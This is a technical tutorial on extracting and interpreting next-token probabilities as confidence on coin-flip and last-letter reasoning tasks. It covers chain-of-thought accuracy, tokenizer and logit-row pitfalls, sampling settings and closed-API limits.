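# Reading a language model's confidence from next-token probabilities on coin-flip and last-letter tasks

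## The two tasks and what a next-token probability is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots use such models to build an answer one item at a time, adding each chosen item to the text before choosing the next. The person reading the answer usually doesn't see the probabilities, but anyone can inspect them in an open-weight model, whose developer has made its parameters available for download. People naturally interpret these probabilities as confidence, so a probability of 0.95 for "no" would mean the model was fairly sure. Two toy problems, one about a coin and one about the last letters of names, are good tests of that interpretation because both have definite answers that a person can work out in seconds.

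Here is a coin question of the usual form:

> A coin is heads up. Ana flips the coin. Ben does not flip the coin. Clara flips the coin. Dev flips the coin. Is the coin still heads up?

Three people turned the coin over, so it shows tails and the right answer is "no". If we add "The answer is" after the question, the model might assign a probability of 0.71 to "no" and 0.26 to "yes", with the remainder spread over the rest of the vocabulary (these numbers are invented for illustration). The 0.71 is the model's probability that "no" comes next in this text, which is different from the probability that "no" is correct. We can also read it as confidence in the answer if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.71 are right about 71% of the time.

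### From logits to probabilities

Models read and write tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a vocabulary often holds more than 100,000 of them. At each position the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "no", 3 for "yes" and 1 for "the", the exponentials would be 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by the total gives 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, the probabilities in the coin example.

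The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change them, and a gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Because the probabilities sum to 1, each token's probability depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own.

To write more than one token, the model repeats the process. It takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it, and computes a fresh set of logits for the longer text. The probability of a whole output $y_1,\dots,y_m$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

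$$p(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor takes everything before it as given. That includes text the model itself wrote a moment ago, mistakes and all.

### The coin task and the letter task

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced both tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wanted problems that are trivial for people but take several steps and require no knowledge of the world. In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, each person in a list either flips it or leaves it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up.

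The coin-flip task involves no randomness, because "flip" here means "turn over". Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) stated this meaning in the question itself in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. If each person who flips the coin counts as 1 and each person who does not counts as 0, the answer is "yes" exactly when the sum is even. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* that this is the parity problem, an old test in machine learning, put into everyday language.

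The coin's final state depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so a method has to track every person. If each person flips with probability one half, someone who has followed all but one person knows nothing about the final state and will score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

In the letter task, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Wei and colleagues made the names by pairing common first and last names at random. Kojima and colleagues used four names per question, so "Nora Felix Ruth Oscar" should give "axhr". Guessing rarely works with four names, because there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible strings of four letters. Even if a third of names ended in "a", a model that always answered "aaaa" would be right only about once in 81 tries.

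The last-letter task is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives tokens, not letters. "Felix" may be a single token, in which case the model must have learned from its training text that the word ends in "x". First letters are easier. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on ten common names, it joined the first letters correctly for nine of them.

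Wei and colleagues did not release a public dataset, so later groups rebuilt the tasks from the description. Kojima and colleagues made 500 four-name items for each task. Stechly and colleagues generated 40 coin items for every number of people from 1 to 28, and 40 letter items for every number of words from 1 to 20. The tasks are useful for studying confidence largely because they are so easy to rebuild. A few lines of code can produce any number of new questions with correct answers, and new questions are unlikely to be in the model's training data. Testing a measure of confidence requires both right and wrong answers from the model, and the experimenter can get both by adjusting the number of steps.

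### Direct answers, chains and kinds of model

A model can answer directly, starting with "yes", "no" or the string of letters. It can also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

The prompt partly determines which of these happens. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. In the standard version, each example is a question followed by its answer. Wei and colleagues added a short worked solution before the answer in every example. The solution in their coin example is to count the flips, note that the count is odd, and conclude that the coin has ended up tails. In their letter example, it is to name the last letter of each word and then join the letters. A model that continues this pattern writes its own worked solution before answering the new question.

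Kojima and colleagues found that the examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they gave the model the question and that reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is", and took the first "yes" or "no" in its output. They used this second prompt to get tidy answers, but it also makes probabilities easier to read because it fixes where the answer should appear.

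Neither technique changes the model's parameters. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the chain as just another product of next-word prediction, so every token in it comes from the same softmax and has its own probability.

How a model responds to a prompt also depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may answer a bare question or continue with more questions, as a page of exercises would. Kojima and colleagues had to cut off the output at the next "Q:" for every model except the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, because the models otherwise kept generating new questions and answers. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, has been trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers, and does so without being asked.

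### Accuracy with and without chains

On both tasks, models are much more accurate when they write out a chain of reasoning than when they answer directly. In the most recent direct comparison on coin flips, *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading models of 2024 on 250 newly written four-person questions. GPT-4o got 73.2% right when it answered directly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 85.2%, while both scored 100% with chains. GPT-4o still scored 100% when the instructions and examples asked for at most five words per step, which cut its answers from 52 tokens to about 17.

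| Task | Model | People or words | Direct (%) | With chain (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | LaMDA 137B | 2 | 49.0 | 99.6 | Wei and colleagues |
| Coin | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 4 | 12.8 or 53.8 | 91.4 or 87.8 | Kojima and colleagues |
| Coin | GPT-4-Turbo | 1–28 | 56.4 | 98.9 | Stechly and colleagues |
| Coin | GPT-4o | 4 | 73.2 | 100 | Xu and colleagues |
| Coin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 85.2 | 100 | Xu and colleagues |
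| Letters | LaMDA 137B | 2 | 5.8 | 77.5 | Wei and colleagues |
| Letters | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 4 | 0.2 | 57.6 | Kojima and colleagues |
| Letters | GPT-4-Turbo | 1–20 | 10.0 | 51.1 | Stechly and colleagues |

The rows differ in prompts and lengths as well as in models, so they can't be used to rank the models. Answering directly sometimes works. For example, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved two-person coin questions without a chain of thought.

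The 12.8% in the second row is oddly low, since guessing would score 50%. The model got that score when the answer prompt included "(Yes or No)", and 53.8% when the prompt was just "The answer is". The same change of wording raised the direct score from 12.7% to 54.3% on StrategyQA, an unrelated set of yes/no questions, so the low score was probably due to the form of the replies and had little to do with coins.

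Chains help so much because the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back, so each new token requires only a small step. To answer directly, the network has to carry out every step internally before it writes its first token. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on a different step-by-step task, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not manage more than six steps in a single turn without chains. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), where models had to track a changing state, performance collapsed when a prompt contained two actions instead of one. It largely recovered when the models wrote down the state after the first action.

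A chain of thought also gives the model more tokens, and hence more computation, before it has to answer. To check whether this alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA 137B write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. Coin accuracy stayed at 50.7% and letter accuracy at 7.2%. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 50.2% and 0.0%, so the gain depended on the model writing out the reasoning before it answered.

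It is less clear how much a model learns from the examples in the prompt. LaMDA's coin accuracy ranged from 99.6% to 71.4% depending on which co-author had written the example chains. The accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, a later and stronger model, depended much less on the examples. When Stechly and colleagues gave it examples with incorrect chains, it still got 96.8% of coin questions right, against 98.9% with correct ones. With no examples, only "Let's think step by step", it got 95.7%. For a model like that, the examples seem mainly to prompt it to write out steps it can already do.

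### What happens as the steps multiply

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, apply the product rule to whole steps of reasoning. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the correct steps for a question $x$ and $y$ is the correct answer, then

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n,y \mid x)=p(r_1 \mid x)\,p(r_2 \mid x,r_1)\cdots p(y \mid x,r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

A small chance of error at each step compounds over a long chain. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, a four-step chain has no errors 96% of the time, but a fifty-step chain has none only 60.5% of the time.

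On the coin task, the final answer is right more often than the whole chain of steps is, because two errors in tracking the coin cancel out. If each of $n$ steps independently goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the answer is right with probability $\tfrac12\left(1+(1-2\varepsilon)^n\right)$. For a 1% error rate and fifty steps that is 68%, and it falls towards 50% as $n$ grows. On the last-letter task, a wrong letter stays wrong. Wei and colleagues noticed more generally that a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning much more often when there are only two possible answers.

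Measured accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate per letter would predict. Wei and colleagues gave PaLM 540B chain-of-thought examples with two-word names, then tested it on names of up to four words. It scored about 99% on two words, 94.8% on three and 63.0% on four. A constant error rate per letter that gives 99% at two words would give about 98% at four, so the individual steps must have become less reliable as the names grew longer than those in the examples.

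Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo on much longer problems. On the coin task, with Wei and colleagues' prompt, it was perfect with one to four people, made occasional mistakes with more, and fell below 90% accuracy only at 31. On the letter task, its accuracy with chains of thought dropped back to the level of direct answers well before the 20-word limit. The wrong answers contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. They conclude that chains of thought mostly bring out a style of answer, and that the examples do not teach the model a procedure it can apply at any length.

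They also argue that compounding errors do not explain the failures, at least in arithmetic. There are 118 sums on two single digits that have a single-digit result, and GPT-4-Turbo got all of them right, yet it still failed on long expressions made up only of such sums. This is good evidence against a fixed error rate, but weaker evidence against errors in the steps, because a sum is easier on its own than in the middle of a long text. Li and colleagues looked at where chains first go wrong and found that on fifty-action coin problems, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The model had lost its place in the list of people, which cannot happen on a one-step problem.

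Li and colleagues' accuracy figures are the most useful for reading probabilities, because all four of their models are open-weight. The models wrote reasoning chains for coin problems with 10 to 50 actions and letter problems with 2 to 10 words. On coins, averaged over the lengths, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.3% and Phi-3 51.2%, about what guessing would score. Llama-3-8B scored 70.0% and Qwen3-8B 98.7%, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to Qwen3's training in reasoning. On letters, Llama-3-8B scored highest at 81.0%, followed by Qwen3-8B at 67.5%, Phi-3 at 53.1% and Qwen2.5-7B at 11.7%. A study of Qwen3-8B's confidence would therefore have very few wrong answers to examine on coins, even at these lengths, but plenty on letters.

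## How to extract token probabilities from an open-weight model

Most people who read token probabilities use one of two free programs. Hugging Face Transformers is a Python library that loads a model and returns its logits directly. vLLM is an engine for running many prompts quickly, and it returns the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, which programmers call log-probabilities or "logprobs". With either program, reading the answer to a coin question takes about ten lines. This pseudocode is close to Transformers:

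```
question = "A coin is heads up. Ana flips the coin. ... Is the coin still heads up?"
text   = chat_template(question, open_reply=True) + "The answer is"
ids    = tokenize(text, add_special_tokens=False)
logits = model(ids)               # one row of scores per token in the text
row    = logits[len(ids) - 1]     # the last row scores the next token
logp   = log_softmax(row)
for candidate in [" yes", " no"]:
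    pieces = tokenize(candidate, add_special_tokens=False)
    assert len(pieces) == 1       # stop if the candidate is not a single token
    print(candidate, exp(logp[pieces[0]]))
```

The program builds the text up to the point where the answer should start, runs the model on it once without generating any text, and looks up two entries in the resulting list of next-token probabilities, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. To read the probabilities after a chain of thought, we insert the chain just before "The answer is" and leave the other lines unchanged.

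Log-softmax is the logarithm of the softmax function:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

For the logits 4, 3 and 1 from the earlier example, the log-probabilities are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, and taking exponentials gives back the probabilities. Logarithms are useful for longer texts, whose probabilities can be too small to store. If each of the 500 tokens in a chain had a probability of 0.8, the chain would have a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which a 32-bit floating-point number can only store as zero. The sum of the logarithms is −111.6, which is easy to store.

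Adding up the candidates' probabilities before comparing them shows whether the model was about to answer. If " yes" and " no" sum to 0.97, it was, but if they sum to 0.02, it was about to write something else, and comparing them reveals little about the coin. Researchers use different thresholds for this sum. folktexts, a research package that reads numerical answers from token probabilities, prints a warning when the digit tokens sum to less than 0.5. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, interpreted a reading only when the permitted answers summed to at least 0.3. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, wrote four versions of a multiple-choice prompt and gave each model the one that put the most total probability on the answer labels.

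### Finding the right row

The commonest mistake is to read the wrong row of logits. The model returns one row for each token in the text, and each row scores the token that comes next. Suppose the text already includes the answer:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | answer | is | no |
| This row scores | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 | position 4 |

The probability of " no" is in row 2, the row for " is". Row 3 has the scores for the token after " no", where a full stop is likely and a second " no" is unlikely. A program that reads row 3 will report a probability near zero for " no", even if its probability in row 2 is high.

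The same mistake can go unnoticed on the letter task. If the model spells "yaah" one letter at a time, a program that reads one row too late for the first "a" gets the probability of the second "a", which may also be high. A quick test is to check that the most likely token in the chosen row matches the token that greedy decoding produces at that position.

Two details of the software make this mistake easier. First, the `generate` function in Transformers can return scores for the new tokens only. The first row of that output already belongs to the first new token, so there is nothing to subtract. Second, when a program runs several prompts together, it pads the shorter ones with filler tokens to make the lengths equal. If the filler is on the right, a shorter prompt's last row belongs to a filler token, so the program has to find the last real token or put the filler on the left.

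### Where tokens begin and end

The pseudocode looks up " yes" with a space in front. Most current tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so "yes", " yes", "Yes" and " Yes" are usually four separate tokens with four separate probabilities. After "The answer is" the natural continuation is " yes". At the very start of a chat reply it is "Yes", with a capital and no space. A program that looks for " yes" there will find almost nothing, however sure the model is. (Adding up the spellings of one answer is a separate step.)

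Strings that are not words split less predictably. The names "Amy Nora Ada Ruth" give "yaah", which is unlikely to be a single token. A typical tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, each time using the highest-ranked merge available in a fixed list. If "a" + "h" ranks highest, "y a a h" becomes "y a ah", and a later merge may give "ya ah". If "a" + "a" ranks highest, the result may be "y aa h". The correct answer could then start with the token "ya" in one model and "y" in another, so the two models' first-token probabilities would not be comparable.

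For an answer of several tokens, we read the probability of each token given the tokens before it, then multiply these probabilities. For example, if "ya" has a probability of 0.6 and "ah" has a probability of 0.9 after "ya", the string "yaah" has a probability of 0.54.

A trailing space in the prompt causes a related problem. If the prompt ends "The answer is ", the tokenizer makes the final space a separate token. In the training text, "is yes" was nearly always split into " is" and " yes", and hardly ever had a lone space token before "yes". In the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen, a word's token includes the space before it but a digit's does not, so a lone space token appears most often just before a number. The trailing space therefore moves probability from both answers to digits, and " yes" becomes especially unlikely because it would put two spaces in a row. The sample prompt in an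 older version of Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, "Hello, my dog is cute and ", contains this mistake.

To find the answer's tokens, we can tokenize the prompt alone and then the prompt with the answer attached. The second list should begin with the first, and the remaining tokens are the answer's. If it doesn't, the tokenizer has joined characters across the boundary between prompt and answer, and we should move that boundary.

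### Chat templates

Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations in which special tokens mark the start and end of each turn. Developers publish this format with the tokenizer as a chat template. Without the template, the model may continue the coin question as a document instead of answering it. If the template does not open the model's reply, the next token is likely to be a turn marker instead of an answer. The template often includes a start-of-text token, and many tokenizers add one too. To avoid a duplicate, the pseudocode tokenizes the prompt without adding special tokens.

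A reasoning model gives "Yes" a tiny probability at the start of its reply, even if the question is trivial, because it writes its reasoning first. To get a direct answer, we have to switch the reasoning off, if the chat template allows it. The folktexts package passes the template a switch for this, called `enable_thinking`.

The position of the answer prompt also matters. A prompt such as "The answer is" can go at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. Li, Wu and colleagues tried both positions with the line "Next outcome:" in a task about a tossed coin of unknown bias (a different task from the parity puzzle). Their test required the model's next-token prediction to follow a written record of 64 tosses and to change when they added new ones. Llama-3.1-8B met the test with the line in the user's message, while Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.8-27B met it with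 the line in the reply. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B met it in neither position. Using one layout for every model would have made some of them look insensitive to the evidence because of the layout, so it is safer to test both on a few items before running thousands.

### Reading during generation and scoring a supplied text

To get the probabilities of a longer answer, we can either let the model write and save the probabilities at each step, or supply a finished text and compute the probability of each of its tokens. Scoring a supplied text takes a single pass, because each row of logits depends only on the tokens up to that point.

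Scoring is more flexible because it also works for answers the model did not give. If the model wrote "yahh" for our four names, we can still supply "yaah" and read the probability of the right answer. We can also supply a chain with a deliberate mistake and read the probability of "yes" after it. vLLM provides scoring through `prompt_logprobs`. vLLM normally reuses earlier computations when several prompts begin the same way, but it recomputes the full prompt when a request includes this option. Scoring twenty candidate answers after the same long chain therefore takes about twenty full passes.

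The two methods should give the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences, if they use the same token sequence and treat the scores the same way. Saving only the text may not preserve the token sequence. For example, a model that has just listed letters one by one may write "yaah" as four single-letter tokens, but tokenizing the saved text again may produce "ya" and "ah", a sequence the model didn't generate and may have given a different probability. Some chat templates also delete the reasoning from earlier replies when they rebuild a conversation, so a program that passes a finished reply back through the template can score the answer without the reasoning that preceded it. Saving the token IDs avoids both problems.

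### Raw scores and processed scores

When a model generates text, the software usually changes the logits before it chooses a token. It may divide them by a temperature, cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or forbid some tokens. Only probabilities computed before these steps describe the model alone, because later ones also reflect the sampling settings. Software often gives the two kinds similar names.

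Temperature is the easiest change to calculate. With temperature $T$, the softmax becomes

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose "no" has a raw probability of 0.70 and "yes" has 0.30. The odds of "no" are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 5.44, and the probability of "no" rises to 0.845.

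| Temperature | "no" | "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 0.7 | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.396 |

Every row of this table uses the same model. Temperature never changes which token is most likely, so it has no effect on greedy answers, but it can make the same answer look uncertain or nearly certain. Anyone who knows the temperature and has the full distribution can recover the probabilities at temperature 1 by raising each probability to the power $T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

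Truncation permanently discards some of the model's token probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.9, a "no" with a raw probability of 0.91 is the only token kept. Its processed probability is exactly 1, and the 9% that the model gave to other tokens can't be recovered from it.

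Repetition penalties are especially likely to distort the probabilities on these tasks, because the answer words often occur earlier in the text. A common version divides positive logits by a fixed number for tokens that have already appeared. In the three-token example with logits of 4, 3 and 1, a penalty of 1.2 on "no" alone lowers its logit from 4 to 3.33 and its probability from 0.705 to 0.55. This could happen with a few-shot prompt whose examples contain "no" but not "yes".

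Transformers and vLLM return the following:

| Program and setting | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Transformers, calling the model directly | Raw logits |
| Transformers, `generate` with `output_logits` | Raw logits |
| Transformers, `generate` with `output_scores` | Processed scores |
| vLLM V1, default (`raw_logprobs`) | Log-probabilities before temperature, penalties and truncation |
| vLLM V1, `processed_logprobs` | Log-probabilities after them |
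| vLLM V0, the older engine | Log-probabilities after penalties and temperature |

The Transformers developers added `output_logits`, which returns the raw values, after `output_scores`. SemanticDiff's *ENH*, a copy of their note on the change, gives yes/no questions as an example of when a user needs those values. Many models come with default sampling settings that `generate` applies unless the user overrides them, so `output_scores` may return processed scores even if the user never set a temperature.

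The change in vLLM is easier to miss because the name of the output stayed the same. In the example above, at a temperature of 0.5, the log-probabilities returned by the V0 engine would give "no" a probability of 0.845, while those from V1 would give it 0.70. vLLM first computes the raw values in 32-bit precision, then applies lists of allowed and banned words, the penalties, the temperature, and finally top-k and top-p. With greedy decoding it stops before the temperature step, so even the "processed" values don't reflect the temperature.

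The exception is constrained output, where the user supplies a grammar or a list of choices and the software blocks every token that would break it. vLLM's *gpu model runner*, the part of the code that runs the network, applies this block before it passes the logits to the sampler, so the sampler computes its "raw" values with the forbidden tokens already excluded. The documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on its own chips, describes the same order for vLLM, with the forbidden logits set to minus infinity before sampling.

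Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.42, "yes" 0.18, and the remaining 0.40 to other tokens, such as those that would begin an explanation. If we limit the output to "yes" and "no", vLLM's default setting would return 0.70 and 0.30. These are correct as relative probabilities, which is how Müller and colleagues used constrained output for their multiple-choice labels, but they no longer show that the model gave 0.40 to other tokens. To get both, we can run the prompt once without the constraint, record the total probability of the two answers, and rescale them ourselves.

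vLLM also returns only part of the distribution unless told otherwise. According to *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on its forum, the default maximum is the 20 likeliest tokens. Users can raise the limit as far as the whole vocabulary, but generation becomes much slower. If " yes" is missing from the list, its probability is not zero. It is at most the probability of the twentieth token, and never more than 1/21, or about 0.048, because at least twenty other tokens are as likely or likelier. The missing token rarely matters for a coin answer, but on the letter task the correct piece of a string can easily fall outside the top 20 when the model gets the answer wrong.

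### Numerical precision and batch size

Two runs with the same tokens and settings can give slightly different probabilities. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. Many open-weight models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. In that format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Graphics chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real discrepancies are much smaller than in this example, though they don't disappear.

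Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the final logits for "yes" and "no" fall in that range, rounding can change the gap between them by up to 0.125. If the true probabilities are 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", the extracted probability of "yes" could then be anywhere between 0.67 and 0.73. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before the softmax, as vLLM does, avoids further rounding but can't restore precision already lost in the model's own arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic throughout, the spacing in the same range is about 0.000002.

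In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user generated text with vLLM, ran the same tokens through Transformers, and compared the log-probabilities. In 32-bit precision, the relative error was below 1%. One token had a log-probability of −0.668, or a probability of 0.51, so a 1% error would change its probability by about 0.003. For a token with a log-probability of −10, a 1% error would change the probability by about a tenth of its value, but that value is only 0.000045. The user suspected that the difference came from either the programs' low-level routines or the order of processing, since vLLM had processed the prompt at once and then added tokens one by one, while Transformers had processed everything together. This was one user's check on one setup, so 1% is only a rough guide.

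The user's script also illustrates the two earlier problems. It subtracts 1 from the position to find the right row, and it divides the logits by the temperature before comparing them with vLLM's values. Because vLLM now returns raw log-probabilities by default, a script that still divided by the temperature would show large apparent numerical errors at any temperature other than 1.

Batch size, the number of prompts run together, can change the results in the same way. The software may split up the sums differently for one prompt than for sixty-four, and a busy server may group the same prompt with different ones each time. The size of the effect depends on the model, chip and software, so the practical check is to run a few dozen prompts both alone and in a full batch and report the largest difference.

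For a single reading after a fixed text, these differences rarely matter, because a change of 0.003 will not turn a confident answer into a doubtful one. They matter more when the model writes a chain first. If two tokens in the chain are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, so greedy decoding picks the other token and everything after it may differ. The final answer's probability is then conditioned on a different chain. To study how stable a reading is, we should save one chain and score it again under each setting, and separately let the model write new chains to see how often they diverge.

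### What closed models reveal

All of this requires running the model ourselves. With a closed model, we get only what the company's interface returns, and at the end of 2026 the newest models return very little. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and users can't set its temperature or top-p either.

Some older OpenAI models give partial access. In an example that a user posted in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for the 20 most likely tokens. Access is less consistent for later models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested several models in the spring of 2026 found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token, but gave a server error when users requested two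 or more alternatives. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user found that the list came back empty when the request also constrained the output to a fixed format.

Google has also restricted access to log probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing values were a bug. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the interface was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that their requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 had worked until that day and then failed.

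On the coin task, the probability of the chosen token alone puts an upper limit on the probability of the other answer. If "no" has 0.70, "yes" can have at most 0.30. But we can't calculate the margin between them, because some of the remaining 0.30 may belong to other tokens. On the letter task, we learn nothing about the correct string when the model writes a wrong one.

Without log-probabilities, we can only ask the same question many times and count the answers. This estimates the probability of each final answer under the company's sampling settings, which users of GPT-6 Astra can't change. It is also slow. If the true probability is 0.70, 100 samples give a standard error of about 0.046, and reducing that to 0.01 takes 2,100 samples. Li, Wu and colleagues read token probabilities from six open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, but had to use sampled estimates for three open-weight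 models with 122 to 397 billion, which were too large to run locally.

### What to record

For someone else to reproduce a set of token probabilities, a study needs to record:

- the exact model and version of its weights, including any compression to fewer bits;
- the tokenizer and chat template, and whether reasoning was on or off;
- the full prompt as token numbers, which also preserves stray spaces and special tokens;
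- the position of the reading, the token numbers of the candidates, and their total probability before any rescaling;
- whether the model wrote the text or the researcher supplied it, with the token numbers of every chain;
- whether the scores are raw or processed, along with the temperature, top-k, top-p, penalties and any constraint on the output;
- the software versions, number format, type of chip, batch size and side of the padding;
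- the random seed for sampled text;
- for a closed model, the date, the interface, the full request and the number of samples.

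## From token probabilities to a score for an answer

A study of confidence usually needs one number per answer, and a next-token distribution has more than 100,000. Suppose a model gives these probabilities after "The answer is" on a coin question (the numbers are again invented):

| Next token | " yes" | " Yes" | " no" | " No" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

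Researchers use several scores to summarize a distribution like this, and here they range from 0.10 to 0.98:

| Score | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.40 | The chance that the next token is exactly " yes" |
| Sum over spellings | 0.50 | The chance that the next token is some spelling of "yes" |
| Renormalized sum | 0.59 | The share of "yes" among outputs that start with "yes" or "no" |
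| Margin | 0.10 | The lead of the likeliest token over the runner-up |
| Two-answer entropy | 0.98 bits | How evenly the model is split between "yes" and "no" |

None of these scores uses the correct answer, so we can compute them even for a question nobody has solved.

### Adding up spellings

The first-token probability, $p(\text{" yes"} \mid x)$, comes straight from the softmax, where $x$ is all the text before the answer. It misses the 0.10 on " Yes", which is the same answer with a capital letter. To include it, we list the tokens $S(a)$ that spell an answer $a$ and add their probabilities:

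$$P(a \mid x)=\sum_{s\in S(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Adding the token probabilities for each answer gives 0.50 for "yes" and 0.35 for "no". This is valid because only one token can come next. Adding can also change which answer is ahead. If " yes" had 0.40, " Yes" 0.02, " no" 0.30 and " No" 0.15, the most likely token would be " yes", but "no" would have the higher total, 0.45 to 0.42.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds the probabilities of four spellings of each word, capitalized or not and with or without a leading space. This sum leaves out other wordings of the same answer. For example, "The answer is tails" also means "no", but the probability of " tails" is still counted in the 0.15.

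Summing token probabilities doesn't correct for a prompt that ends in the wrong place. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compares putting the space before a multiple-choice letter at the end of the prompt with putting it in the same token as the letter. Keeping the space with the letter raised the accuracy of all 15 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. On another benchmark, it raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by more than 11%.

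### Renormalizing over the allowed answers

Renormalizing divides each answer's total by the total for all the allowed answers $A$:

$$q(a \mid x)=\frac{P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{b\in A}P(b \mid x)}$$

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" gives 0.50/0.85, or 0.59. This ignores the 0.15 on other tokens, which is harmless when that share is small. But a model that gave "yes" 0.010 and "no" 0.007 would also score 0.59, even though it would write something else 98.3% of the time.

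Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and asked whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 of 100 readers would get it right. Qwen3-4B usually began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example, it gave "A" a probability that rounds to 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Renormalizing over the five numbers still produced a forecast.

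Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.49. AUC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When Guo and colleagues began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

The ratio can still be useful when the total is tiny. Guo and colleagues also tested a score from lm-polygraph, a library of confidence measures. This score uses the probability of "True" when a model judges its own answer. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically received less than one ten-millionth of the probability. The raw score had an AUC of 0.47, but renormalizing over the two words raised it to 0.86. A small total is therefore a warning that the renormalized score may not work, but only a comparison with the correct answers can show whether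 it does. Raising the total doesn't guarantee better answers either (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023).

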